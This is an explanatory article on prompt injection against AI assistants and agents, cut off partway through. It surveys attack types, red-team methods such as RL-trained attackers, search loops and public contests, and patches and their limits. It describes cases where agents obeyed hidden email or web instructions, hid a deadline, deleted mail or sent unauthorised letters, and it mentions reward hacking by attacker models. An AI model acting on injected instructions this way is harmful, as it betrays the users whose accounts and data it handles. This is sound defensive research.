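# Defending AI assistants against prompt injection, and why patching single exploits is not enough

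## What prompt injection is and why AI assistants obey it

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, the kind of program that runs ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. An attacker writes text that makes the model follow instructions its user or developer did not authorise, and places it where the model will read it, such as in a web page, an email, a shared file or a chat message. The attacker only needs a way to get text to the model and does not have to break into any system.

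The harm from an injection depends on what the model can do. A chatbot that obeys one gives the user a bad answer. An agent, meaning an assistant that also operates tools such as a mail client, a browser or a bank account, can send messages, delete data or make payments. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of how these attacks work, reports that OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software security risks, has put prompt injection at the top of its list for language-model applications in every edition since 2023. The survey also cites a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 injections. An exploit is a particular injection that works against a particular system. EchoLeak, an exploit from 2025, could extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without the victim clicking anything. A patch is a change that stops a known exploit, whether by a rule, a reworded prompt,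 a filter or further training.

On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which he asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to translate a passage into French. The passage contained an order to write something else, and GPT-3 followed it, even when his prompt included a warning that the passage might contain tricks. The next day, Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, described this as a security hole and proposed the term "prompt injection". Models have since become much harder to fool this way, though subtler injections still work. When Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, planted a plain fake command in a web page, all but one of the models they tested obeyed it in at most 2% of trials.

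### One email, from start to finish

In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to look through unread mail and report anything urgent. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, built this scenario for a public competition in red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its failures before others do. The assistant calls the mail tool, which returns the text of several messages. One concerns a contract deadline with money at stake. Another looks like marketing, but its body contains an instruction from an attacker to mark the deadline message as read and leave it out of the summary.

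The model treats this as part of its task and calls the mail tool a second time. All the ordinary software involved works as designed, and the mail software carries out the request because the assistant has the user's permissions. The user receives a summary of everything else and misses the deadline.

The developer of such an assistant controls its standing instructions (the system prompt) and its tools, but not what arrives in the inbox. The user controls the request and usually sees only the final answer. There may be a log of the tool calls, but Dziemian and colleagues think such logs are too long and complex for people to inspect in practice. The attacker controls the body of one email. Outside a competition, the attacker cannot see the user's request or the other mail, and often cannot see the list of tools. Contestants could read the conversation up to the point of attack and knew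 the exact tool call they had to provoke, so Dziemian and colleagues present their results as an upper bound on vulnerability to a single message, not as an estimate of how often such attacks happen.

The instruction can also be invisible to the user. Anthropic describes a vendor's email with white text on a white background that instructs the assistant to forward confidential mail to an outside address before drafting the replies the user wanted. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* reports a demonstration that OpenAI ran on its own browser agent, in which the user asked for an out-of-office reply and the agent sent the chief executive a resignation letter. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) describes attackers who split an attack into complementary pieces, spread them over several inputs, and leave the agent to combine them as it works.

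### One sequence of tokens

A language model works by predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. A conversation appears on screen as messages from separate speakers, but the model receives it as one sequence of tokens. Before each call, software called the chat template joins the messages and puts special tokens around each one to mark its role. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives code for this step. In the email case, the sequence contains the system prompt, the user's request, the model's call to the mail tool, and then the tool's output, which includes the attacker's paragraph. The model predicts its next action from the entire sequence.

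Developers train models to use the role markers to follow an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of message sources in which the system prompt outranks the user and tool output has no authority. But a role marker is only one input to the model's prediction, and other features of the text can outweigh it. This makes it weaker than a file permission, which an operating system enforces whatever the file contains.

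*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the problem to the first step of the computation. A standard model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and uses the same embedding whether the token belongs to an instruction or to data. The word "forward" therefore has the same embedding in the user's request and in a stranger's email. The model has to work out from context which one is an instruction, and it learns to do so only in training.

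Ye and colleagues measured how badly models can misidentify the role a text belongs to. They took neutral web text, wrapped identical passages in the markers for five different roles, and trained simple classifiers to tell the roles apart from the model's internal activity. Because only the markers differed, the classifiers could learn only how each marker affected that activity. The researchers then relabelled the users' text in 200 real conversations as tool output. Across four open models, the classifiers still gave this text a 76 to 88% probability of being user text and never more than a 20% probability of being tool output, which shows that the markers did not determine how the models represented its role.

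How a model registers text also matters for its behaviour. In a further experiment, Ye and colleagues planted a fixed command to upload a private file in web pages that an agent summarised, framing the command in 212 different ways. Over 1,000 attempts, the command succeeded 2% of the time where it registered as least like user text and 70% of the time where it registered as most like it. This correlation does not establish causation. Better evidence comes from a related attack that imitates the model's own reasoning. When the researchers reworded the forged reasoning to remove its characteristic style but keep the argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The probed models are mid-sized (20 to 120 billion parameters), and the largest commercial models, whose internals outsiders cannot inspect, may separate roles better.

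### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

Damianakis and Psounis write the model's input as a context C = (s, u, d). Here s is the system prompt, u the user's message, and d the data: retrieved documents, tool outputs, web pages, stored memories. The model should follow s and u and treat d purely as material to work on. An injection adds attacker's text x to u or to some part of d, and the attacker looks for the x that maximises

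Pr[ J(R, O) = true ],

where R is the model's response, O is the attacker's objective, and J is a judge that returns yes or no. A probability appears because the same input can produce different responses on different runs.

An injection is direct if x is in the user's message. The user is then the attacker and wants to override the developer's rules, for instance by making a shop's support bot recommend a competitor. If x is in the data, the injection is indirect. The attacker is then a third party who takes no part in the chat, and the user, whose request was harmless, is often the victim.

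Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person prompting the model. Greshake and colleagues showed that a chat sidebar in Microsoft's browser would act on web page text that the human reader could not see. They also listed other routes: pages planted for a search engine to find, emails sent to an assistant, comments and code in public repositories, and snippets that users copy from a website and paste into the chat. The products they attacked are no longer in use, but all of these routes are still open, and agents have since added more, such as the descriptions that come with third-party tools.

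Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection, although people often confuse the terms, as Willison (2024) complained. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get past the model's safety training to obtain content it has learned to refuse, such as instructions for a weapon. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) distinguishes attacks by who gives the instruction. In a jailbreak or a direct injection, an authenticated user who has a right to give instructions asks for something that isn't allowed. In an indirect injection, the instruction comes from someone with no right to instruct the assistant.

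Injection and jailbreak overlap, but Damianakis and Psounis argue that neither contains the other. The shop's bot that recommends a competitor has been injected but not jailbroken, because it broke the shop's rule and no safety rule. Asking a forbidden question of a model with no system prompt is a jailbreak but not an injection, because there is no instruction to override.

### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

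Web programmers have dealt with a similar problem for nearly thirty years. Websites query their databases in a language called SQL. If a site builds each query by pasting the visitor's input into a line of code, a visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can get the database to run it. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder in it and sends the value separately, so the database never runs the value as a command, whatever it contains.

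In 2022, Willison saw that developers were building GPT-3 applications by pasting text together in the same careless way, and he hoped for an interface that would take instructions and data as separate parameters. OpenAI already had a model with two such fields, but injections in the data field still worked. Four days after his first post, Willison (2022) admitted in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to beat prompt injection reliably. By April 2023, he thought parameterised prompts would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the current language model architecture.

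In December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing the two does harm. Fixes for older flaws such as SQL injection work, he argues, because the machine already handles commands and data differently, and the fix only has to enforce that difference. A language model has no such distinction; inside it "there is only ever 'next token'". Training, filters and labels on the data try to add one. They can make attacks less likely to succeed, but he doubts that they will ever eliminate the vulnerability as parameterised queries did for SQL injection. OpenAI said much the same that month, as Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*.

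David C would rather call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into using them on their behalf. A team that believes its assistant will sometimes be confused will restrict what the assistant can do, and will drop the project if it cannot accept the remaining risk, whereas a team that believes it faces a kind of SQL injection will look for the fix.

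Zverev and colleagues start from the same comparison but are more hopeful, because engineers may be able to add what the architecture lacks. Their method, ASIDE, rotates the embedding of every data token by a fixed angle, so the same word is represented differently in an email and in a request. The surrounding software determines which tokens to rotate, and nothing an attacker writes can change that. Without any training on attacks, ASIDE cut the average attack success rate from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of indirect injections, and from 45% to 36% on a harder one. This is a real gain on small open models, but it falls far short of the protection of a parameterised query, which prevents SQL injection by design.

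Perfectly separating instructions from data might still not be enough. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, imagine an email that asks for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The email contains no hidden command, only a claim that may be false. If an assistant ignores all such claims, it will also ignore genuine approvals, but if it believes them, it will sometimes pay a fraudster. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian therefore argue, informally, that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate requests. This assumes the assistant cannot check the claim. The argument is much weaker when the assistant can look up the approval in the company's own records, but many claims that arrive by email can't be checked this way.

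### How researchers count successful attacks

The attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal, and interpreting it requires knowing what the researchers counted. Dziemian and colleagues divide successes by attempts. Across some 272,000 attempts on models of late 2025, their rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one of its main experiments, *GPT-Red*, by Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), instead counts a scenario as a success for the attacker if at least one attack on it works. The two methods can give very different rates. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, so this calculation only illustrates the size of the gap.

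Who writes the attacks, and when, matters just as much. A static attack set is a list of injections written before the defence under test and not changed in response to it. An adaptive attacker observes the defence and revises the attack until it works or the budget runs out. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tried both on one email assistant. The static attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time, while a program that kept revising its messages reached 96.7%.

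Many published figures come from AgentDojo, a simulated workplace built by Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024). It has 97 user tasks across four environments: office work, Slack, banking and travel. Each security test pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal, and ordinary code checks the outcome, such as whether money was transferred or an email was sent. AgentDojo started with 629 of these pairs, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts over 900. Its designers intended others to add adaptive attacks, so an AgentDojo score can come from either adaptive or non-adaptive attacks.

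## How red teams find injections that work

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes an adaptive attack as a loop of four steps. The attacker proposes candidate injections, scores them by running them against the target, selects the most promising, and updates whatever produces the next batch. The researchers used this loop to break twelve published defences.

Scoring candidate injections is the hard step. In the email case, the attacker wants the assistant to make the tool call that marks the deadline message as read. If the score records only whether that call happened, all failed candidates score the same, including those that nearly worked. Attackers therefore look for more detailed signals, and the signals available depend on how much of the target they can see. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. A white-box attacker can inspect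 the model's parameters and internal activity. The other two levels are black-box, where the attacker sees only the model's output, either with the probability the model gave each possible token or as text alone.

### Four ways to run the loop

Gradient methods need white-box access. They calculate how a small change to each token's embedding would affect the probability of the response the attacker wants, then swap in real tokens that come close to the best change. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a well-known example, takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to produce a 20-token suffix. Gradient methods work less well on text than on images because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed slightly. Nasr and colleagues found gradient attacks unreliable, used one against only a single defence, and recommend the other three forms.

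In reinforcement learning, the attacker is a language model, and training changes its weights. Nasr and colleagues gave their attacker five rounds per session. In each round, it received the target's last response and a score, then wrote a new candidate. After 32 sessions on the same case, the training algorithm made the moves from the better sessions more likely. The method can work with only the target's text output, but for several defences the score depended on the probability the target assigned to the desired words, which requires the middle level of access.

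The score is also a weak point, because a model in training will exploit any gap between the score and real success. In one experiment, the attacker could choose both the word it had to make the target say and the text around it. It learned to repeat a string many times, since language models tend to continue repetitions. This raised the score without testing the defence. Researchers call this reward hacking, and Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand to rule it out.

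Red teams can use a language model to improve a pool of candidate injections without changing the model's weights. In Nasr and colleagues' version, Gemini 2.5 Pro receives the attacker's goal and a selection of past attempts with their results, then writes eight new variants. A second model grades each result from 1 to 10, because pass-or-fail results alone would reduce the search to random guessing. The program sorts the best candidates by length and diversity so that one successful type does not fill the pool. On AgentDojo tasks with no added defence, this search succeeded in every scenario against Gemini 2.5 Pro and in 75% of them against GPT-5 Mini, compared with 30% and 0% for AgentDojo's standard fixed attack. Successful searches took a median of 13 queries against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 58 against GPT-5 Mini.

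People can find working injections by trying one, seeing what the agent does, and using their own judgement to revise it, with no other access to the system. For their study, Nasr and colleagues held a contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. A successful injection earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens submitted, so contestants had a reason to keep revising after their first success.

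### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

The email that hid a contract deadline comes from a larger contest of this kind, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran it over three weeks with $40,000 in prizes, and several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes helped design it. Dziemian and colleagues report that 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. They sent 67,634 of these to the judges, and 8,648 passed, about 3% of all attempts. The organisers hid the models' names and shuffled them for each contestant so that nobody could pick a target by reputation.

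The agent used tools such as a mail client or a shop's order system in 18 scenarios, worked on code in 15, and operated a screen with mouse and keyboard in 8. The harmful action always resembled the agent's real work. For instance, the attacker might have to get a coding agent to insert a backdoor while it fixed a bug. This makes the test harder for the model than one in which the attacker tries to turn a request for a weather report into a bank transfer.

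Since most users read only the final answer, the organisers also required attacks to leave no sign of the injection or the harmful action in that answer. The competition used two judges. The tool judge was an ordinary program that compared the agent's actions with the target action. The prompt judge was a language model that scored the final answer from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, and each score had to pass a threshold of 7. The organisers took this threshold from earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data. Both judges applied in 32 scenarios, the tool judge alone in seven, and the prompt judge alone in two.

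Because of the concealment rule, the published rates understate how often attackers got control. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its answer also satisfied the prompt judge in about half of those, giving it a published rate of 8.5%, the highest in the contest. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 took the harmful action in 1 to 3% of attempts. If an assistant emails a confidential file to a stranger, telling the user afterwards does little to undo the harm.

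A model with a low attack success rate per attempt can still be vulnerable on many different tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most robust model, with 0.5% of attempts succeeding, but contestants broke it at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. They broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The rates and these counts exclude four pilot scenarios.

For every model, the number of successes grew roughly in line with the number of attempts. The growth didn't level off, as it would have if contestants had been running out of weaknesses to exploit. But the organisers removed only exact duplicates, so a contestant who found a good template could reword it slightly and score again. For Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, successes began to rise much faster when contestants discovered templates that worked widely. The steady growth is therefore good evidence that further attempts kept succeeding, but much weaker evidence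 that contestants kept inventing new kinds of attack.

Dziemian and colleagues looked for such templates by grouping successful attacks with nearly identical wording. The largest group had 63 attacks, which worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. These attacks presented the situation as a simulation and included a fake control panel, whose orders the models treated as privileged. Developers could train a filter to recognise this template, but it worked on models from several companies, which suggests that the models share a weakness. Dziemian and colleagues suspect the weakness comes from how developers train models to follow instructions.

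They also sorted all attempts into 27 strategies. Forged reasoning had the highest success rate, at 4.3%, which fits Ye and colleagues' finding that text in the style of a model's own reasoning is unusually persuasive. But most strategies succeeded between 3% and 4% of the time, and success depended far more on the model attacked than on the strategy used.

The organisers then reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the others between 44% and 81% of the time, while none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open model, worked on Opus. This suggests that attacks on strong models carry over to weak ones, but rarely the other way round. The attacks worked 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro, which had not taken part, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of this improvement is probably real, but 344 of the attacks had been selected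 because they beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, and nobody had yet had the chance to adapt any to Gemini 3 Pro.

Some of the contest's conditions made attacks easier than they would be in practice, and others made them harder. Contestants knew more about their target than most real attackers would, and the organisers asked vendors to switch off their filters. Ten of the 13 models also ran without the step-by-step reasoning, or thinking, that many assistants now use before they act. In the reruns, 35% of attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded without thinking and 30% with it, so thinking might also have lowered the rates for some other models. But contestants had a single turn and could not follow up on a partial success. Each attack ran only once per model, and the same attack often failed when the organisers repeated it. The models all belong to the 2025 generation, so the ranking is of historical interest, but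 the patterns of growth and transfer may last longer.

### OpenAI's attacker for Atlas

A vendor cannot hold a public contest each time it changes its agent. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated alternative for Atlas, a browser with an agent that can read pages, click and type for the user. The attacker is a language model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning. It works in this order:

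1. While reasoning about its goal, such as getting the agent to send a certain email, the attacker drafts an injection.
2. It sends the draft to a simulator, which runs the Atlas agent as if the agent had come across the injection during a task.
3. The simulator returns the full trace, meaning the agent's reasoning as well as its actions.
4. The attacker reads the trace, revises the injection and runs the simulation again, several times if necessary, before it commits to a final attack.

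The process has two nested loops. The inner loop improves a single injection without changing the attacker's weights. The outer loop trains the attacker on its successes and failures, so that it gets better at drafting and revising injections.

The attacker learns much more from the trace than from a pass or fail result. If the agent does not send the email, it may never have opened the planted message, or it may have read the instruction and decided it looked suspicious. Each case calls for a different revision. OpenAI does not show outsiders the agent's full reasoning, so its own attacker has an advantage over them. The company hopes that this advantage, together with its computing power, will let it find exploits before criminals do.

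OpenAI chose reinforcement learning to find attacks mainly because an attack's success can be measured only at the end. In its demonstration, the agent had to find the planted email, abandon the out-of-office reply, and then write and send a resignation letter on the user's behalf before the attack succeeded. Reinforcement learning can work from the final outcome alone, so nobody has to define how to score the steps along the way. It tries many attacks and makes the choices behind the successful ones more likely, even if nobody knows which choice mattered. This takes a large number of trials, each of which means running the agent through a whole task.

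According to OpenAI, the attacker can steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, whereas most earlier automated attacks produced a fixed phrase or one wrong tool call. OpenAI says the attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red-teaming or in outside reports. OpenAI is describing its own product and published only one worked example and no success rates, so outsiders cannot check how often the attacker succeeds or how varied its attacks are. The company trained a new version of the agent against the attacks and released it to all Atlas users.

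### Smaller attackers, and why they repeat themselves

Academic groups have trained attackers at a much smaller scale. Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) introduced RL-Hammer in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, and it has become a common tool for testing defences. *Heads of Security* (2026) applies it to newer targets, including GPT-5.6 Luna. In its set-up, the attacker is a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 310 cases from InjecAgent, a collection of simulated agent tasks. The attacker writes 80 attacks per step for 1,240 steps, so one training run produces about 99,000 attacks, over a third as many as the Arena's contestants made in three weeks. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) used five A100s, data-centre chips that first appeared in 2020, for a shorter run.

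RL-Hammer uses an algorithm called GRPO. For each goal, the attacker writes a group of K candidates. Candidate i gets a reward rᵢ of 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't. The algorithm then calculates the candidate's advantage,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + ε),

where r̄ is the average reward in the group, σ is the standard deviation, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes candidates with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If one candidate in a group of eight works, its advantage is about 2.6, and each of the seven failures gets about −0.4. If none works, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from the group. Against a target that gives in to one attack in a thousand, more than 99% of groups would be like this.

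An attack model trained by trial and error needs some of its attempts to succeed before it can learn much, and early successes are especially rare in prompt injection. *Learning to Inject*, by Chen, Zhang and Tramer, points out that a jailbreak only has to make a model generally compliant, while an injection has to produce a particular tool call with the right parameters, which random candidates almost never do. RL-Hammer deals with this by training against the defended model and an easier one at the same time. Successes against the easier model give the attacker something to learn from early on, although what works there may not work on the defended model.

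*PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) explains that an attacker also becomes repetitive when few of its attempts succeed. When only a handful of candidates work, training reinforces whatever they have in common, including features that had nothing to do with their success. The next candidates resemble them more closely, so the attacker is less likely to find anything different, and the next round narrows the range further. Eventually the attacker produces variations on one text and stops learning. Yin and colleagues call this entropy collapse, after the standard measure of how spread out a model's choices are.

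PISmith, their own attacker, changes GRPO in two ways. When entropy falls below a set level, it adds a reward for varied output, and this reward is larger when few attacks are succeeding. It also multiplies the advantage of each success by

γ = 1 + (γmax − 1)(τ − r̄)/τ

whenever the average reward r̄ is below a threshold τ. With γmax at 5, a very rare success counts almost five times as much as usual, and the multiplier falls to 1 as successes become common.

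The PISmith paper reports tests on Meta-SecAlign-8B, a small model that Meta trained to ignore injections, using 13 sets of tasks such as answering questions from documents. Hand-written attacks succeeded in 4 to 7% of attempts and search methods in 11 to 21%. Plain GRPO reached 5% and RL-Hammer 48%, while PISmith reached 87% after training on only 100 examples from one of the 13 sets. Its success rate fell to 9% without the entropy reward and to 57% without the multiplier, so most of its advantage comes from continuing to explore.

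AgentDojo was harder because the agent there has to carry out a whole task with the correct details. Against GPT-5-nano, PISmith succeeded in 24% of attempts and the best fixed template in 2%. Adding training tasks from a second simulated environment raised PISmith's rate to 52%, which suggests that the lower rate was due more to limited training than to the target's resistance. All the targets in these tests were small or inexpensive models, so the results may not carry over to the largest ones.

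PISmith's entropy reward keeps the search going until something works, but it doesn't ensure that the search finds many different attacks. Entropy measures variety in the choice of tokens, and an attacker can phrase a single trick in many ways. The extra reward also shrinks once attacks succeed often. PISmith's good results on unfamiliar tasks could come from many different attacks or from one very general trick, and success rates alone don't distinguish the two.

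Rewarding variety directly has had mixed results. *PIPETTE* (2026) describes RL-Hammer experiments with a bonus for candidates that differed from each other in wording or meaning. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that a similar bonus sometimes produced more varied attacks that worked on unfamiliar goals, but it made training less stable, and some runs ended with very poor attackers. Training on many goals seems to help more. When the researchers trained an attacker on a single goal with an automatic detector as the judge, they got simpler attacks and more reward hacking.

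Rankings of these attackers also need caution, since papers that introduce an attack tend to find that it beats the others. *AutoDojo* (2026) compares RL-Hammer and PISmith with its own attack on a GPT-4o-mini agent, at first giving all three the same budget of trial attacks. When the two trained attackers got the larger budgets from their original papers, both improved against nearly every defence, PISmith substantially, though AutoDojo's attack was still the strongest against eight defences. A trained attacker may therefore do poorly in a comparison only because it was not trained for long enough.

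### People and programs compared

Nasr and colleagues made the most direct comparison between human attackers and automated search, on 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both their contestants and their search program had attacked. Between them, the contestants succeeded on all 29, while the program succeeded on 69%, with up to 800 queries per combination.

People did better overall, but up to several hundred contestants worked on each combination, while the program got a single run even though its results varied a lot from run to run. Only three contestants attempted all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded in 75%, slightly ahead of the program, and the other two did worse than it. This suggests that the program matched a good individual and that the crowd's strength came from its variety. These results are from 2025, and OpenAI has since tested GPT-Red, its newer trained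 attacker, against human red-teamers.

The costs of human and automated attacks are hard to compare. The Arena paid out less than $5 in prizes per successful attack, but that leaves out the organisers' work and all the hours of contestants who won nothing. Counting attempts does not help much either, since a program may make far more of them and still finish sooner. The practical difference is that a company can run a program again overnight after every change to its agent. A trained attacker model can also write an injection for an unfamiliar task straight away, whereas search starts from scratch on each new case.

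Nasr and colleagues' search program tried encodings, other languages and fake system logs, among other things, but the researchers noticed no entirely new strategy. OpenAI says its Atlas attacker did find some. Attacks from crowds are also less varied than the number of participants suggests. The 50 most active contestants accounted for about 88% of the activity in the Arena, and in four of the five groups of near-identical attacks, one person wrote every attack. Finding one more expert may add more than recruiting another hundred casual participants.

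Vendors can see more of how their own agents work than outside attackers can. Contestants in Nasr and colleagues' study could follow a stream of the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but nobody outside OpenAI gets the full reasoning that its Atlas attacker uses. A criminal usually sees even less than a contestant. Someone who plants an injection to obtain a file will know if the file arrives, but *Learning to Inject* notes that they need an environment they control to learn whether the user's own task also succeeded. Criminals can build a copy of a popular assistant to practise on, though, and they have no deadline. Nasr and colleagues therefore want companies to tell their human red-teamers exactly which defences are in place, following the long-standing security principle that a defence should hold even when the attacker knows how it works.

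### What a red-team result can establish

One working injection proves that a failure exists in the system and setting that the red team tested. Repeating the injection shows how reliably it works. An unsuccessful search proves much less. If n independent attempts all fail, the success rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, or about 0.03% after 10,000 failures. But this bound applies only to further attempts of the same kind by the same attacker. It does not cover attackers with different ideas, who matter most in security.

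Suppose a red team had tested Claude Opus 4.5 with the 276 attacks in the Arena's rerun set that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL. The attacks would have had a 0% success rate, and the team could have accurately reported that the model resisted hundreds of proven injections from a large public contest. Yet the same set contained 44 other attacks that had already succeeded against Opus. For this reason, Nasr and colleagues argue that an evaluation can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken", and that this result is meaningful only if the evaluators tried as hard as they could to break it.

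## Why patching one exploit leaves the class open

Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome*, from August 2025, describes one exploit before and after its fix. Claude in Chrome is a browser extension that lets Claude read pages, click and fill in forms for the user. In one red-team test, an email imitating an employer's notice about mailbox hygiene asked the recipient to delete emails and claimed that no further confirmation was necessary. While working through the inbox, Claude selected the user's emails and deleted them without asking. After Anthropic added new safeguards, Claude called the same email a likely phishing attempt and did not act on it.

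Anthropic had rewritten the system prompt, blocked Claude from some categories of website, such as financial services, and begun to test classifiers that look for suspicious instructions. It does not say which change stopped the email attack. That makes the fix harder to judge, because each kind of patch blocks a different range of attacks.

### What each kind of patch blocks

The quickest patch blocks a particular string or web address. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, describes how Google protects Gemini in products such as Gmail and Docs. The rules are kept in a central policy engine, so staff can add one that matches the text of a new attack without waiting to retrain a model. Gavish calls these rules "point fixes". A rule against the deletion email might match one of its sentences. This would stop every copy, which is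 valuable if an attacker has sent thousands, but the attacker only has to reword the sentence to get past the rule. David C advises developers to be wary of lists of forbidden phrases because an attack can be rephrased in endless ways.

A rule can also block a route, however the attack is worded. EchoLeak, the exploit against Microsoft 365 Copilot, got data out by having the application load an image from an outside address. Google (2025) explains that Gemini's software does not display images from external addresses, which prevents this kind of leak. But the rule closes only that route, and it would not have stopped the deletion email, which did its damage without sending anything out of the mailbox.

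A warning in the system prompt covers more wordings of an attack than a patch for a single exploit. A developer might tell the model that an email can never authorise a deletion, which would apply to polite and stern requests alike. But the model reads the warning in the same sequence of tokens as the attack, so the warning only makes the model less likely to obey the attack and can't guarantee that it won't. Google repeatedly revises its instructions and measures how well the new versions resist attacks.

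Vendors can also retrain an injection classifier, a separate model that scans content for injected instructions. One email provides only one training example, so Google first uses a system called Simula to generate variants of each attack in its catalogue. Google then trains the classifier on some variants and keeps others for testing. This teaches the classifier to recognise attacks that resemble the original, even if the wording is new. But the training and test examples come from the same catalogue, so a good test score shows that the classifier recognises new variants of known attacks. It is little evidence that the classifier would recognise kinds of attack that nobody has catalogued.

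The last option is to train the assistant's model on the exploit, rewarding it for ignoring the injection while it finishes the user's task. Both Google and OpenAI do this. Training is potentially the broadest kind of patch, because what the model learns from a malicious email may carry over to a calendar entry or a shared document without anybody writing a rule for either. But it is slower than changing a rule, and developers cannot tell from the new weights how broadly the model will apply what it learned, so they have to test it again with attacks it has not seen.

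### From one input to every input

An exploit proves that one input works, whereas robustness is a claim about every input an attacker could choose. Let A be the set of all texts that an attacker could place where the assistant will read them. For each text x in A, let p(x) be the probability that the attack succeeds, which is the quantity Pr[ J(R, O) = true ] from the first section. Finding an exploit means finding one text x₀ for which p(x₀) is high. An assistant is robust up to some small tolerance θ if

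p(x) ≤ θ for every x in A.

A vendor that patches an exploit and runs it again learns that this one exploit is now unlikely to work. The attacker can use any other exploit in the same class that is still likely to work.

Suppose, for illustration, that every injection has five features: its claimed sender, stated reason, language, hiding place, and requested action. If each feature has ten variants, there are 10⁵, or 100,000, possible combinations. Blocking one exact exploit leaves 99,999 of them, while blocking one variant completely, such as every injection that claims to come from the security team, leaves 90,000. Five patches that each block one variant of a different feature still leave 9⁵, or 59,049.

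The count doesn't show how many combinations work. If one in a hundred does, and the blocked variant was no more effective than the others, removing the first 10,000 combinations would block about 100 working attacks and leave about 900. A patch does better if it removes the variant that worked best. Training can also weaken many variants at once, which a count of blocked combinations doesn't reflect.

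By the same arithmetic, if a vendor blocks all ten variants of any one feature, no combination remains. Nobody can block every reason an email might give, because people can always invent another. Blocking every variant is more realistic for the actions an assistant can take, since those depend on tools that the vendor chose and can list, so a patch can probably achieve the most there.

### Why wording cannot settle the matter

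A vendor can't reliably tell injections from legitimate text by their wording, because whether an instruction is legitimate depends on who wrote it and what the user wants. Suppose an email contains the sentence "Please send the signed contract to the address below." If a colleague wrote it and the user has asked the assistant to deal with that colleague's requests, the assistant should send the contract. If a stranger wrote it and the user asked only for a summary of the inbox, the assistant should not. A filter that reads only this sentence must give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

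Users often want assistants to follow instructions that other people wrote. A programmer may ask a coding agent to install a package by following its documentation, and a manager may ask an assistant to carry out everything in the minutes of a meeting. OpenAI advises users of its Atlas agent against broad requests, such as asking it to review their emails and take whatever action is needed, because this latitude makes it easier for malicious content to influence the agent. But broad requests are also among the more useful ones, and a user who asks an assistant to act on their emails gives some authority to whoever sends them.

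The deletion email in Anthropic's test exploited this overlap. Employers do ask staff to delete old mail, so a rule against all such requests would also block the genuine ones. A defence can do better if it compares the content with the user's request. For example, deleting mail clearly goes beyond a request to summarise it. The comparison helps less when the user asked the assistant to do whatever the emails require, since almost any action could fit.

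OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real-world attacks have become less like simple commands to override earlier instructions and more like social engineering, which means manipulating people with a plausible story. Such a story contains few words that a filter could safely forbid.

### Fixes that researchers bypassed

One patch to ChatGPT blocked a single method of attack but left the underlying route open. *ShadowLeak* (2025), from the security company Radware, describes an exploit that worked when a user had connected ChatGPT to Gmail and allowed it to browse the web. The victim did not have to click on anything. Radware reported the exploit privately, and OpenAI confirmed and fixed it before Radware published on 18 September 2025.

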